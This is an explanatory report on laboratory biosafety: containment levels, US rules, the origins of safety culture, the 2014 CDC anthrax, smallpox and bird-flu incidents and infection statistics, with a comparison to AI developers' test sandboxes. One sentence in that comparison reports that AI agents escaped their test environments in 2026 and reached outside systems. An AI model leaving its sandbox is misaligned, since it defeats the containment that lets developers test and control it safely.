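# Safety culture in biology and chemistry research laboratories, and what it suggests for AI developers

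## What are biosafety, laboratory safety and safety culture?

Biosafety means preventing biological agents in laboratories, such as bacteria, viruses and toxins, from accidentally infecting people or being released. Biosecurity means preventing the theft and deliberate misuse of the same materials. Laboratory safety is broader and also covers hazards such as the solvents, gases and pressurised vessels in a chemistry department. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards when nobody is checking.

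Microbiologists have caught the diseases they were studying, pathogens have escaped from laboratories into the surrounding community, and university chemists have died in fires. Investigators of the worst cases often blamed management and habit as well as faulty equipment. Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed some of the terms and rules of laboratory safety, so people with no connection to microbiology now argue about what laboratories' safety record shows.

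### The four biosafety levels

Containment means the physical and procedural barriers that keep a hazard inside the place where people study it. For biological agents, there are four standard sets of barriers, called biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4), and each adds controls to those of the level below. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the choice of level depends mainly on how readily the agent infects, how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and what the laboratory plans to do with it.

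Microbes handled at BSL-1 do not consistently make healthy adults ill. CDC's example is a harmless strain of *E. coli*. People work at an open bench and wear coats and gloves as needed. The University of Richmond's *BSL designations* requires little more than a door between the lab and the rest of the building.

BSL-2 is for moderate hazards such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes many skin and wound infections. Because these microbes can harm the people handling them, most of the precautions added at this level protect those people. Staff get specific training in handling pathogens, the laboratory restricts access during work, and any step that might cause splashes or a fine spray (an aerosol) takes place in a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that protects the worker, the sample and the room.

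BSL-3 adds protection against infection through the air. The example agent is *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis and infects people who breathe it in, so the building must be designed to help contain it. Staff pass through two sets of doors, and LabCE, a training provider, also lists negative airflow, which means that air moves from the corridor into the laboratory.

BSL-4 is for agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which often kill and may have no vaccine or treatment. Its equipment includes gas-tight cabinets with filtered air, and full-body suits kept at positive pressure so that air flows out through any tear. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) notes that, as a precaution, a newly found virus is also handled at BSL-4 if it is related to a BSL-4 agent and nobody yet knows how it spreads. In 2022 the federal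 register of laboratories holding the most dangerous agents listed 187 organisations with BSL-3 laboratories and 8 with BSL-4. The national total may be higher, because laboratories that hold none of these agents need not register.

### Assessing the risk before work starts

The main US reference on biosafety is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research. Its core principle, according to the foreword, is "protocol-driven risk assessment", in which scientists start from the written plan of the experiment and work out what could go wrong. The editors explain that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

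The manual's procedure has six steps. The laboratory identifies the hazards of the agent, then those of the procedure, and then chooses a biosafety level. It consults a biosafety professional or committee, checks that the staff can do the work safely, and keeps reviewing its precautions after the work begins. When data are limited, the manual advises erring on the side of caution.

Microbiologists sort agents into four risk groups by the harm they do to a healthy adult. The risk of working with an agent also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the person doing it, so the risk group alone doesn't determine the biosafety level (BSL). People often assume it does, which the World Health Organization (WHO) called a misconception in the draft fourth edition of its laboratory manual. For example, LabCE explains that a clinical laboratory can do some tuberculosis testing under BSL-2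 practices but needs BSL-3 once it grows and manipulates cultures of the bacterium.

### Who does what in a research laboratory

The principal investigator (PI) leads a research group, holds its grants and directs its work. Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate and work on short contracts) do most of the experiments. They usually depend on the PI for their project, their pay and a reference for their next job, which can make it harder for them to say that an experiment should stop.

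The safety office is the university or institute's environmental health and safety staff, who work outside the research group. They train people, inspect rooms and advise on hazards. For chemicals, US law also specifies a chemical hygiene officer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, defines this officer as a qualified employee who gives "technical guidance" on the laboratory's safety plan. The definition covers only guidance, so any power to halt an experiment has to come from the employer.

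An institutional biosafety committee is a local body that reviews certain biological experiments before they begin. It must review work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or made. Many universities also send it experiments with pathogens and other hazards, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this is voluntary.

The institution formally sets the biosafety level in consultation with the PI. Michigan Tech's guidance to staff places more responsibility on the laboratory director, who is "specifically and primarily responsible" for assessing the risks and applying the right level, while the committee can help and review. In practice, the scientist who most wants the experiment done often writes the first assessment of its risks.

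### Which US rules are binding

The manual that defines the biosafety levels is advisory, not law. Its editors say they did not intend it as a regulatory document, though they recognise that some people use it as one. It becomes compulsory only when another body requires it, for instance when a federal agency makes following it a condition of a grant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that the United States had no national standards for designing, building or operating high-containment laboratories.

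The select agent regulations are law, and they cover the pathogens and toxins on a federal list, which had 68 entries in August 2024. They were a response to crime and terrorism more than to accidents. Congress ordered controls on transfers in 1996, after a former member of a white-supremacist group had obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and extended them to possession and use after the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The federal code, in eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, now requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to have a certificate of registration or an exemption. Organisations must write biosafety, biosecurity and incident response plans, their staff undergo federal background checks, and the health department's inspector general can fine violators. Each organisation also appoints a Responsible Official with authority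 to ensure compliance. This role is separate from that of the principal investigator, who answers for the science, according to the text of the regulations in Chan Robles' *42 C.F.R. Part 73*.

The NIH Guidelines, which require biosafety committees, fall between advice and law because institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding. Scientists did much to shape them. In the 1970s, researchers paused their work on recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the risks, and recommended a cautious restart, which NIH wrote into its Guidelines the following year. Institutions must register their committee and report significant accidents within thirty days. They must immediately report an evident exposure at BSL-2 and even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 (NIH, 2026).

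Chemistry has its own binding rule, the OSHA laboratory standard of 1990. Employers whose staff use hazardous chemicals in laboratories must write a chemical hygiene plan, appoint the officer described above and establish safe working practices. The standard applies to industrial and clinical laboratories as well as academic ones.

No general federal law covers laboratory biosafety, according to the Congressional Research Service, and federal biosafety policies mostly do not reach privately funded work. In a 2023 survey of biosafety standards, Hadshar concluded that a rich American could lawfully make a dangerous influenza virus in a basement so long as the purpose was peaceful. Hadshar also cites Paul Berg, one of the Asilomar organisers, who recalled that companies followed the NIH Guidelines more faithfully than almost any university, even though only the universities had to. Berg's explanation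 was that a company with a plant in the middle of a town could not risk frightening its neighbours. This is one participant's memory, but it is a reason to doubt that binding rules are always followed better than voluntary ones. Strict rules also did not prevent the anthrax and smallpox incidents of 2014 in the government's own laboratories.

Parts of this system are changing. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing the agency's Guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing microbes. The comment period runs until 19 October. A separate government-wide policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits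 Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a move away from lists of named pathogens. Institutions will have to examine all their life-science research for these risks, and agencies have up to 120 days to explain how.

### Safety culture, and where the term came from

The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test after its operators had put it into a condition that virtually guaranteed an accident. *Chernobyl*, a retrospective by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, cites a review which concluded that nobody had ever articulated a number of vital operating policies, so the operators had not violated them. Nor had anyone told the plant's management how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power.

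An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, introduced the term later that year in its report on the post-accident review meeting. The term had already caught on by the time the group defined it five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

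Under this definition, managers supply a framework of clear responsibilities, enough money and staff, training, and audits by people outside the chain of production. Individuals respond to that framework, above all with a questioning attitude. The group held that good procedures are necessary but not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It also expected safety culture to be hard to measure, since every manager who read the report was likely to answer, "But this is what we do already." It proposed looking for visible signs of people's attitudes, and ended the report with pages of questions for self-examination, which it distinguished from a yes/no checklist.

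Later writers have not agreed on a single definition. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, guidance for the British rail industry, collects several, including "the way we do things around here". Most share the idea that an accident can have causes far removed from the person operating the equipment. ICSI's *What is safety culture?* illustrates this with two disasters of 1986, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and traces both to failures that had built up gradually inside the organisation.

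### Operating a plant and exploring the unknown

Nuclear stations, railways and airlines do operational work, which means they repeat a known task and try to keep it from going wrong. When an airline crew approaches a runway, other crews have landed the same type of aircraft there thousands of times, engineers have worked out what happens if an engine fails, and a short checklist can cover most of what matters. By contrast, a doctoral student about to combine two compounds that nobody has combined before may not know how much heat the reaction will give off or whether the product will be stable once it dries. She will probably change tomorrow's steps because of what she sees today.

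Her work is exploratory research, whose steps and hazards are partly unknown when it begins. Laboratories do both exploratory and routine work. Occupational Health & Safety's *Implementing the OSHA Lab Standard* (2017) explains that the OSHA standard is for places that use small amounts of chemicals on a "non-production basis". Most quality-control laboratories fall outside it because they test product after product. Research groups also do plenty of routine work. They store solvents, dispose of needles and sterilise waste in much the same way every week, and a standard operating procedure (a written, approved set of steps) suits these tasks as well as it suits a pilot's.

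### AI developers and their test environments

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings in a program until it produces useful text, computer code or other output. Because engineers do not program the resulting abilities directly, a company learns much of what a new model can do by testing it after training. Many of the tests now involve AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code, to complete a task. Developers run these agents in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a computing environment meant to keep their actions away from outside systems. For example, a developer might have an agent attack a mock company network to measure how well it can break into computers, while barriers keep it off real ones.

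People compare AI developers with laboratories because both make or modify things whose properties they do not fully know, hold them behind barriers while studying them, and decide largely for themselves how strong the barriers should be. Anthropic also modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels. In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and reached outside systems, and commentators likened the incidents to laboratory leaks.

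## How did anthrax and smallpox slip past controls at US government laboratories in 2014?

CDC enforces the select agent rules together with the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In the summer of 2014, it admitted that its own scientists had moved possibly live anthrax out of containment and had unknowingly sent a dangerous bird flu virus to another laboratory. In the same weeks, a scientist clearing out a cold room near Washington found smallpox virus that nobody knew was there. Nobody is known to have fallen ill in any of these cases, but that doesn't tell us much about how often laboratory workers are infected by the pathogens they study. The inquiries that followed are detailed enough to reconstruct what people did, in places minute by minute.

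### Anthrax at CDC

The anthrax work was a pilot project at CDC's Bioterrorism Rapid Response and Advanced Technology laboratory in Atlanta, which supports about 150 laboratories that respond to biological and chemical threats. The staff wanted to know whether a mass spectrometer, a machine that can recognise bacteria by their proteins, would identify anthrax faster than growing a culture. They planned to prepare the samples for the machine at BSL-2, so they first had to inactivate the bacteria at BSL-3, treating them so that they could no longer grow or infect.

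They borrowed the method from another CDC group, which had used it on three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis. According to CDC's own review (CDC, 2014), the *Brucella* group treated the bacteria with ethanol, then with formic acid for ten minutes, and then added the solvent acetonitrile. The group spread a little of the extract on a plate of growth medium and watched it for 48 hours. If nothing grew, the group could move the extract to a BSL-2 laboratory.

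This worked because *Brucella* does not form spores, the dormant forms in which anthrax bacteria can survive chemicals strong enough to kill growing cells. Removing spores takes an additional step, such as passing the extract through a very fine filter.

The bioterrorism laboratory's supervisor told a fairly new scientist to get the protocol and try it on dangerous strains of eight select agents, including anthrax. The written protocol did not include a procedure for checking that the bacteria were dead. The scientist discussed the check by telephone and concluded that 24 hours on the plate was enough for it. A colleague wondered whether filtering would change the machine's readings, so on 5 June the scientist filtered half of each extract to find out, not as a safety measure.

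After 24 hours none of the 16 plates showed growth. The scientist carried the extracts to a BSL-2 room next door and, between 6 and 12 June, took portions to two other laboratories. The plates should have gone into the autoclave, a steam steriliser, but the scientist had trouble opening its door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June, eight days after the experiment, a colleague took them out to throw them away and saw anthrax growing on the plate that held the unfiltered extract. CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the autoclave door had opened.

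CDC put most weight on the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. A reviewer who knew about spores could have stopped the experiment at the planning stage. Two published articles had described filtering anthrax when preparing it for this type of machine, and one had found that formic acid did not sterilise the anthrax. The supervisor had also insisted on using dangerous strains in case harmless ones gave different readings, although the manufacturer states that the machine cannot distinguish strains of the same species.

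The shortened wait may not have mattered much. CDC doubted that another 24 hours would have prevented the transfer, because the chemicals had damaged the spores and chemical residue on the plate could have slowed any growth. The more serious error was to assume that a method proven on one kind of bacterium would work on another.

The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent vials of anthrax DNA to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a private laboratory. Tests at Livermore found live bacteria in the vials. The sending laboratory then introduced new quality checks and required its principal investigator to sign before any DNA from a select agent left the building. Staff didn't follow these procedures in 2014, but it is debatable whether they broke them, because the procedures covered DNA and the new extracts were protein. The scientist knew that colleagues filtered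 all anthrax DNA before it left BSL-3, but assumed that protein extracts didn't need filtering because the borrowed protocol had no such step.

After the mistake was discovered, CDC and a state laboratory in Michigan tested the treatment properly. It killed every growing anthrax cell, but 50,000 spores still produced four colonies after CDC kept them in the chemicals for 24 hours. The extracts that left containment had also been treated for 24 hours, compared with ten minutes for the extract that produced growth on the plate. CDC judged it "extremely unlikely", though not impossible, that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax.

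Working out who might have been exposed took longer. In the first week, Medical Xpress (2014) reported 86 potentially exposed employees, at least 52 of them on antibiotics. The number grew, and *Postexposure Prophylaxis After Possible Anthrax Exposure*, by Nolen, Traxler and colleagues, reports that CDC at first recommended treatment for 237 people. After about four days, CDC told 195 of them to stop because doctors had checked where each person had been. It advised the other 42 to take antibiotics for 60 days and have three doses of vaccine. At least 31 of the 42 did not finish the course, mostly because they thought their risk was low, and Nolen and colleagues thought they were probably right. None of the 42 developed anthrax.

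The count was slow partly because staff often followed a colleague through a secure door without swiping their own cards, which left gaps in the entry records. For the first week nobody was clearly in charge of the response, and some scientists learned of the incident when they saw colleagues closing and decontaminating nearby rooms.

USDA inspectors found problems that do not appear in CDC's report. According to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*, staff had carried unidentified material between laboratories in two Ziploc bags and stored anthrax in refrigerators in an unrestricted hallway. One refrigerator had its key in the lock. The inspectors had to track down some of the containers themselves. CDC received these findings the day before it published its own review and said that was too late to include them.

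### Smallpox in a cold room

On 1 July 2014 a senior scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was packing up a cold room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, because FDA was moving its laboratories. On a shelf in the back corner he found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They held 327 sealed glass vials, six of them labeled as variola, the smallpox virus, or its milder form. WHO had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and since then only two places, one at CDC and one in Russia, were supposed to keep the virus.

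FDA (2016) never learned who had made the vials or how they got into the cold room. The labels dated them to between about 1946 and 1964, before the building was completed in 1968. The building first housed an NIH division that became part of FDA in 1972. Several FDA laboratories had shared the cold room since 1992, and the scientist recalled that there were already things in it when he arrived.

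Nobody was responsible for everything in the room. FDA had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when the remaining smallpox stocks were meant to go to the approved repositories, or in 2003, when the federal select agent programme took effect. Registration under the select agent rules could not cover vials that no living employee knew about.

In July 2014, CDC's director announced that virus from two of the six vials had grown in laboratory tests, so at least two still held live smallpox virus after half a century or more in storage. FDA's review does not give its own count of vials with live virus. CDC destroyed the vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

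Staff also mishandled the vials after finding them. The scientist and his division director looked through the boxes, left them in the cold room and went to tell a senior colleague, who was out. The senior colleague called NIH's Responsible Official five hours after the discovery and was told to bring the boxes over. She and the division director put them into a larger box with their used lab coats and gloves and sealed it with packing tape, and she carried it alone to another building. Investigators later found one damaged vial in the boxes. Judging by its label, it probably held an extract of normal spleen with no pathogen. FDA found that its staff had not followed the federal guidelines for packing and moving select agents.

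Other laboratories then searched their own stores. CDC reviewed more than 8 million samples and in September 2014 found stray select agents, including eight vials of the bacterium that causes botulism and six of *Brucella*. A one-time search does not keep samples from being forgotten later. FDA also made a named person responsible for each storage unit and required departing scientists to hand over or destroy the materials they held. These measures address how the vials came to be forgotten.

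### Bird flu in the wrong vial

When CDC found the anthrax growth, a team in its influenza division had known for three weeks about a separate mistake and had not told its managers. On 17 January 2014, a scientist had put two bird flu viruses, H9N2 and H5N1, into cell cultures in the same room. H9N2 causes mild disease in poultry, while H5N1 kills poultry and, in the strain involved, is also highly dangerous to people.

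The scientist said they had followed good practice, starting with H9N2, disinfecting the cabinet for 30 minutes and only then opening the H5N1. This takes at least an hour and a half. Investigators worked out from door and freezer records that the scientist left the suite only 51 minutes after opening the freezer, and that included a compulsory shower. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) could not establish exactly how H5N1 had got into the H9N2 culture, because nobody had kept notes.

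The team was under pressure to produce data for a February meeting at which WHO reviews flu strains for vaccines. The division usually supplies at least half the data for that meeting. The team also had no approved written procedure for handling both viruses on the same day, although the branch's quality system held more than 500 documents. In a quick search, the investigators found two procedures for the same cell culture task, only one of which included a control.

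In March CDC sent some of the H9N2 culture to a USDA poultry laboratory in Georgia, which wanted it for a vaccine study. Before shipping it, the team had tested for H9N2 but not for other strains. Chickens at the USDA laboratory died, although they should have survived H9N2, and on 23 May its staff told CDC that the sample contained H5N1. The CDC team leader confirmed this the same day but did not tell anyone higher up. Another CDC team went on using the contaminated virus until 23 June, when its leader questioned some odd results. CDC's senior leadership learned of the contamination on 9 July, almost seven weeks after the first team leader did.

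The team leader had reasoned that no virus had been released, and so there was nothing to report, because both laboratories had worked with it at BSL-3 with extra precautions. The federal guidance allowed this reading because it did not describe an unauthorised shipment as a release. CDC's notification charts covered only exposure, injury and illness, and its compulsory training included no similar scenario. CDC concluded that sound judgement should still have led the team leader to report the incident.

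One control did work. USDA requires BSL-3 with extra precautions for every foreign bird flu virus, including mild ones such as H9N2, so people who believed they had a mild virus were already working behind barriers strong enough for H5N1. The rule protected them without their needing to know what was in the vial, and CDC knows of no human exposure.

### Live anthrax in the post

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live spores in anthrax that the US military had supplied as dead. The anthrax came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that used gamma radiation to kill the bacteria and then sent them to laboratories developing tests and treatments. Staff had tested each of the 86 lots Dugway had produced since 2004, found no live spores and issued what they called a death certificate.

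A re-test of the 33 lots still in stock, using a new CDC method, found live spores in 17. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) traced samples from those lots to 194 laboratories across all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later put the number of shipments at 575. Dugway had sent them through FedEx and other commercial carriers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016), 31 workers took antibiotics and nobody fell ill. Allen, Hendricks and colleagues' *Compliance with Postexposure Prophylaxis for Exposure to Bacillus anthracis* found that 21 of the 22 people exposed at a US air base in South Korea completed their treatment. These were military personnel under close monitoring, which may explain why a much larger share of them finished than at CDC.

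Part of the difficulty was that staff could not prove a lot was free of live anthrax spores without testing all of it, which would use it up. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory that holds even one live spore must register. If ten live spores remain in a lot and staff test a tenth of the material, the chance that all ten are in the untested part is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so even a perfect test would pass the lot about one time in three. The Army investigators also raised the possibility that irradiated spores repair themselves over time, so that a test straight after irradiation would have found nothing. They recommended that the government consider exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. The Army would benefit from that change, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

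The official inquiries reached different conclusions about how much people were to blame. A Pentagon review in July 2015 found that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly, but that the protocols were deficient in radiation dose, testing and the prevention of contamination, Inside Defense reported. The deputy defence secretary called the shipments "a massive institutional failure", according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. By December, U.S. Army investigators had found a "culture of complacency" at Dugway going back to at least 2008. Managers had played down earlier mishaps or blamed outsiders, and some staff had manipulated or carelessly filled in the records certifying that the anthrax was dead. The investigators named twelve people, including two former commanders, whom the Army should consider holding accountable. But they could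 not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, because the science of inactivation was so uncertain.

They also criticised the inspections. Inspectors came only every two or three years and announced their visits, so laboratories prepared and did less select agent work while the inspectors were there. The inspectors read the written procedures and checked that rooms were sound and clean, but did not examine how staff produced the inactivated anthrax. That step had failed, and no inspection had detected it. Three years later, GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) credited the Defense Department with progress on the Army's 35 recommendations but still called for better management of the programme.

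### What the outside experts found at CDC

After the 2014 incidents, CDC asked eleven outside experts in biosafety and laboratory science to examine the whole agency. They surveyed staff, visited the high-containment laboratories and talked to scientists and managers. In their report, *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (January 2015), they found that CDC leaders' commitment to safety had been "inconsistent and insufficient", and that many staff saw safety as "something separate from and outside the primary missions" of research and public health.

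Many employees did not understand how the agency responded to accidents, or how information about the response reached people outside the laboratories involved. The experts found it disturbing that negative answers were most common among people working at BSL-3 and BSL-4, especially those with a master's degree. They published no percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The review bodies described in the previous section had little oversight of this work. CDC's institutional biosafety committee reviewed only recombinant DNA research, so it would not have reviewed the anthrax experiment even if the laboratory had written a plan. Risk assessments varied between laboratories or were not done at all. Many scientists thought the safety office focused mostly on compliance and knew too little about laboratory work, and scientists in some divisions had little contact with the office.

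A significant share of staff also feared that reporting an incident would cause trouble for themselves or for CDC. The experts recommended that people face personal consequences only for failing to report. In its anthrax report the previous July, however, CDC had promised "appropriate personnel action" against those who had contributed to the incident or could have prevented it. Some scientists complained to the experts that corrective measures had also affected laboratories that had been working safely.

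The experts thought that at least some laboratories put biosecurity ahead of biosafety. In the case of the H5N1 shipment, everyone they interviewed had worried about breaking the select agent rules, and nobody mentioned a similar worry about biosafety. But CDC's own investigators had heard that the team leader first worried about a colleague's wasted work, and the branch chief about whether the virus had reached other laboratories or left BSL-3, which is a biosafety concern. People's accounts may have changed once the rule-breaking became a scandal. The experts did hear the same emphasis on select agent violations in other interviews, so their point doesn't depend only on the H5N1 case.

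### What had changed by 2016

On 11 July 2014, CDC stopped all biological material from leaving its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and by October it had cleared 52 of them to resume transfers. Also in October, the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, citing the recent incidents. Yet after five months of reviewing such transfers, CDC reported that possibly live Ebola virus had left one of its high-containment laboratories by mistake on 22 December and that a technician may have been exposed to it.

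In 2015 CDC appointed Steve Monroe, a microbiologist with nearly three decades at the agency, to a new post overseeing laboratory safety and reporting to the director. It also set up a Laboratory Safety Review Board, which must approve every protocol for moving biological material from BSL-3 or BSL-4 to a lower level and can suspend any protocol that staff are not following properly. CDC's *OADLSS Report of Progress towards Addressing the Recommendations of The Advisory Committee* (2015) explains that the agency created this board instead of expanding the role of its biosafety committee. CDC had also opened an anonymous reporting channel and trained 161 staff in risk assessment.

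The outside experts returned that year and found progress, but also resistance. According to Government Executive's *CDC Makes Modest Progress in Improving Lab Safety* (2016), so few staff answered a second safety survey that the experts called the response "disappointingly low". Some people, especially contractors, still feared retribution if they reported an accident. Others felt that much of the agency's response had been paperwork, and that signing a form did not necessarily improve the culture. The low response rate also makes the survey a weak measure of whether attitudes had changed, since the most fearful or frustrated staff may not have answered.

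According to Monroe's testimony to Congress, *Laboratory Safety at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2016), CDC had fully carried out 11 of the outside committee's 19 recommendations and 44 of an internal group's 148 by April 2016. These figures do not show whether the laboratories had become safer. Monroe also described what he called a test of the new structure. The previous month, a CDC worker had caught *Salmonella*, almost certainly at work. DNA tests matched the infection to the strain the worker had been handling, and the worker recovered. The infection came from a BSL-2 laboratory, where the new board had no role. But CDC told Congress and the public as soon as the DNA results came in, whereas in 2014 its leadership did not hear about the bird flu incident for almost seven weeks.

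## How often do laboratory workers catch what they study?

There is no reliable figure for how likely a laboratory worker is to be infected by the pathogen they study. A laboratory-acquired infection is any infection caught through laboratory work, whether or not anyone noticed an accident. Researchers have counted these infections by surveying laboratories or searching published reports, and a few governments require laboratories to report accidents. These methods give very different numbers, and none includes a good count of the people at risk.

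### Surveys and literature reviews

The largest early survey was an American one by Sulkin and Pike, who in 1951 reported 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal, from about 5,000 laboratories. According to Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, the infections involved 69 pathogens, and bacteria caused 775 of the cases. Only 215 infections, or 16 per cent, followed a recognisable accident. By 1976, Pike had collected 3,921 cases, including 164 deaths. The most common diseases on his list were brucellosis, Q fever (a bacterial infection that people usually catch from farm animals), typhoid, viral hepatitis and tuberculosis.

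Later researchers mostly searched the published literature instead of surveying laboratories. Byers and Harding, in *Laboratory-Associated Infections*, reviewed cases published since 1979 and compared them with the surveys of 1930 to 1978. They considered a literature review a stopgap until somebody collects more comprehensive data. They thought systematic reporting would let people assess whether containment practices work.

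Blacksell and colleagues searched medical papers and three online collections of infection and outbreak reports for the years 2000 to 2021. They found 309 infections with 51 pathogens, and eight deaths. Three of the seven people infected with *Neisseria meningitidis*, which causes meningitis, died. Plague killed two people, and the other three deaths were from *Salmonella* Typhimurium, Ebola virus and the agent of mad cow disease.

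Half of the 309 cases were *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. One outbreak accounted for 109 of them, more than a third of the worldwide total for two decades. It affected students in microbiology teaching laboratories and staff in clinical laboratories across 38 US states. The 109 cases include some children who lived with a student or employee, because the original figures did not separate them.

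The total depends heavily on where people looked. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the cases and 85 journal articles supplied 143, so a search of journals alone would have missed more than half. The United States accounts for 238 cases, which probably reflects how often Americans investigate and publish infections more than how dangerous their laboratories are.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a newer review by an overlapping team, covers 2000 to 2024 and includes 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three extra years are unlikely to explain all of the increase, and much of it probably comes from a wider search or different rules for including cases. Research laboratories reported 276 of the infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories, which test patient samples,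 reported 227 infections and five deaths.

### Mandatory reporting in the United States and Canada

US laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent to CDC and USDA's Federal Select Agent Program. A release means that a worker was exposed or that the agent got past the primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet, so a needlestick counts. Releases usually aren't escapes from the laboratory. A loss means that a laboratory cannot account for some of its material.

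The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) recorded 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts for 2024. Laboratories later found the material in one of the losses. The other eight were record-keeping problems, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In 231 of the releases somebody was exposed at work, and 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment. The programme recorded no illness, no death and no spread outside a laboratory.

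Of those 945 people, 876 were from organisations not registered to hold select agents. Many of these organisations are hospital or diagnostic laboratories, whose staff may not know that a patient's sample contains a select agent until after they have handled it. The 8,902 people with federal approval to work with select agents are therefore the wrong group to compare with most of the exposures.

The table below compares 2024 with some earlier periods. The figures for 2004 to 2010 come from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, and the campaign group Judicial Watch published the official figures for 2018. The other rows come from the programme's accounts of 2020 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022) and 2023 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2024).

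| Period | Reports of releases | Resulting infections or illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 (seven years) | 639 | 11 |
| 2018 | 193 | 0 |
| 2020 | 158 | 1 |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 |

Laboratories filed about 91 reports a year in the first period and three times as many in 2024, although the number of approved workers fell from 10,639 in 2010 to 8,902. Infections did not rise with the reports. One explanation is that laboratories now report minor exposures they once would have ignored, but there were too few infections to tell whether this is right.

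The programme also covers only part of laboratory work. It reports that no laboratory worker has died from select agent work in a regulated laboratory since it began in 2003. Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in the United States since 2000, and the plague bacterium is a select agent. Both statements can be true, because the programme can exempt weakened strains from its rules and a death could have occurred before 2003. *Salmonella*, the most common cause of infection in the review, is not a select agent.

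Canada's rules cover more pathogens, requiring licensed facilities to report exposures to anything in Risk Group 2 or above, which includes *Salmonella*. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) counted 71 confirmed exposure incidents that year, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection, with *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two had suspected infections. Their annual figures from 2016 to 2024 add up to 507 exposure incidents, 14 confirmed infections and 19 suspected ones. About 3 per cent of the reported incidents involved a confirmed infection, or between 6 and 7 per cent if all the suspected infections were real.

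Tran and colleagues calculated 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The difference was not statistically significant. They thought the rise since 2022 might reflect a return to normal work after the COVID-19 pandemic and laboratories' greater familiarity with the reporting system.

Private companies held 523 of the 1,052 licences and reported six incidents, while academic institutions held 221 and reported 24. This fits Paul Berg's recollection that companies were more careful than universities, but the difference could also arise if companies reported a smaller share of their accidents or if a typical company licence covered less laboratory work.

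### Why the counts do not give a rate

We would need to know how many people work with pathogens, and for how long, to calculate an infection rate. Canada counts licences, and Tran and colleagues list the missing workforce figures as a limitation of their data. The United States counts people approved to handle select agents, but an approved person might work with them every day or hardly at all. None of these sources gives a total for the much larger number of people who handle ordinary pathogens such as *Salmonella*.

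The number of infections is uncertain too. Some people are infected without becoming ill, and Blacksell and colleagues left out studies that tested staff blood for such infections. Others fall ill with something they could have caught outside the laboratory. DNA tests identified the source of a CDC worker's *Salmonella* infection in 2016, but a hospital technician with a few days of diarrhoea may never be tested.

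Many known infections also go unpublished. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a review of more serious incidents, concluded that no earlier list was complete, partly because published cases depend on self-reporting. Workers may also fear the consequences of reporting, as some did at CDC. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories may under-report even where the law requires them to report, and that nobody can estimate by how much.

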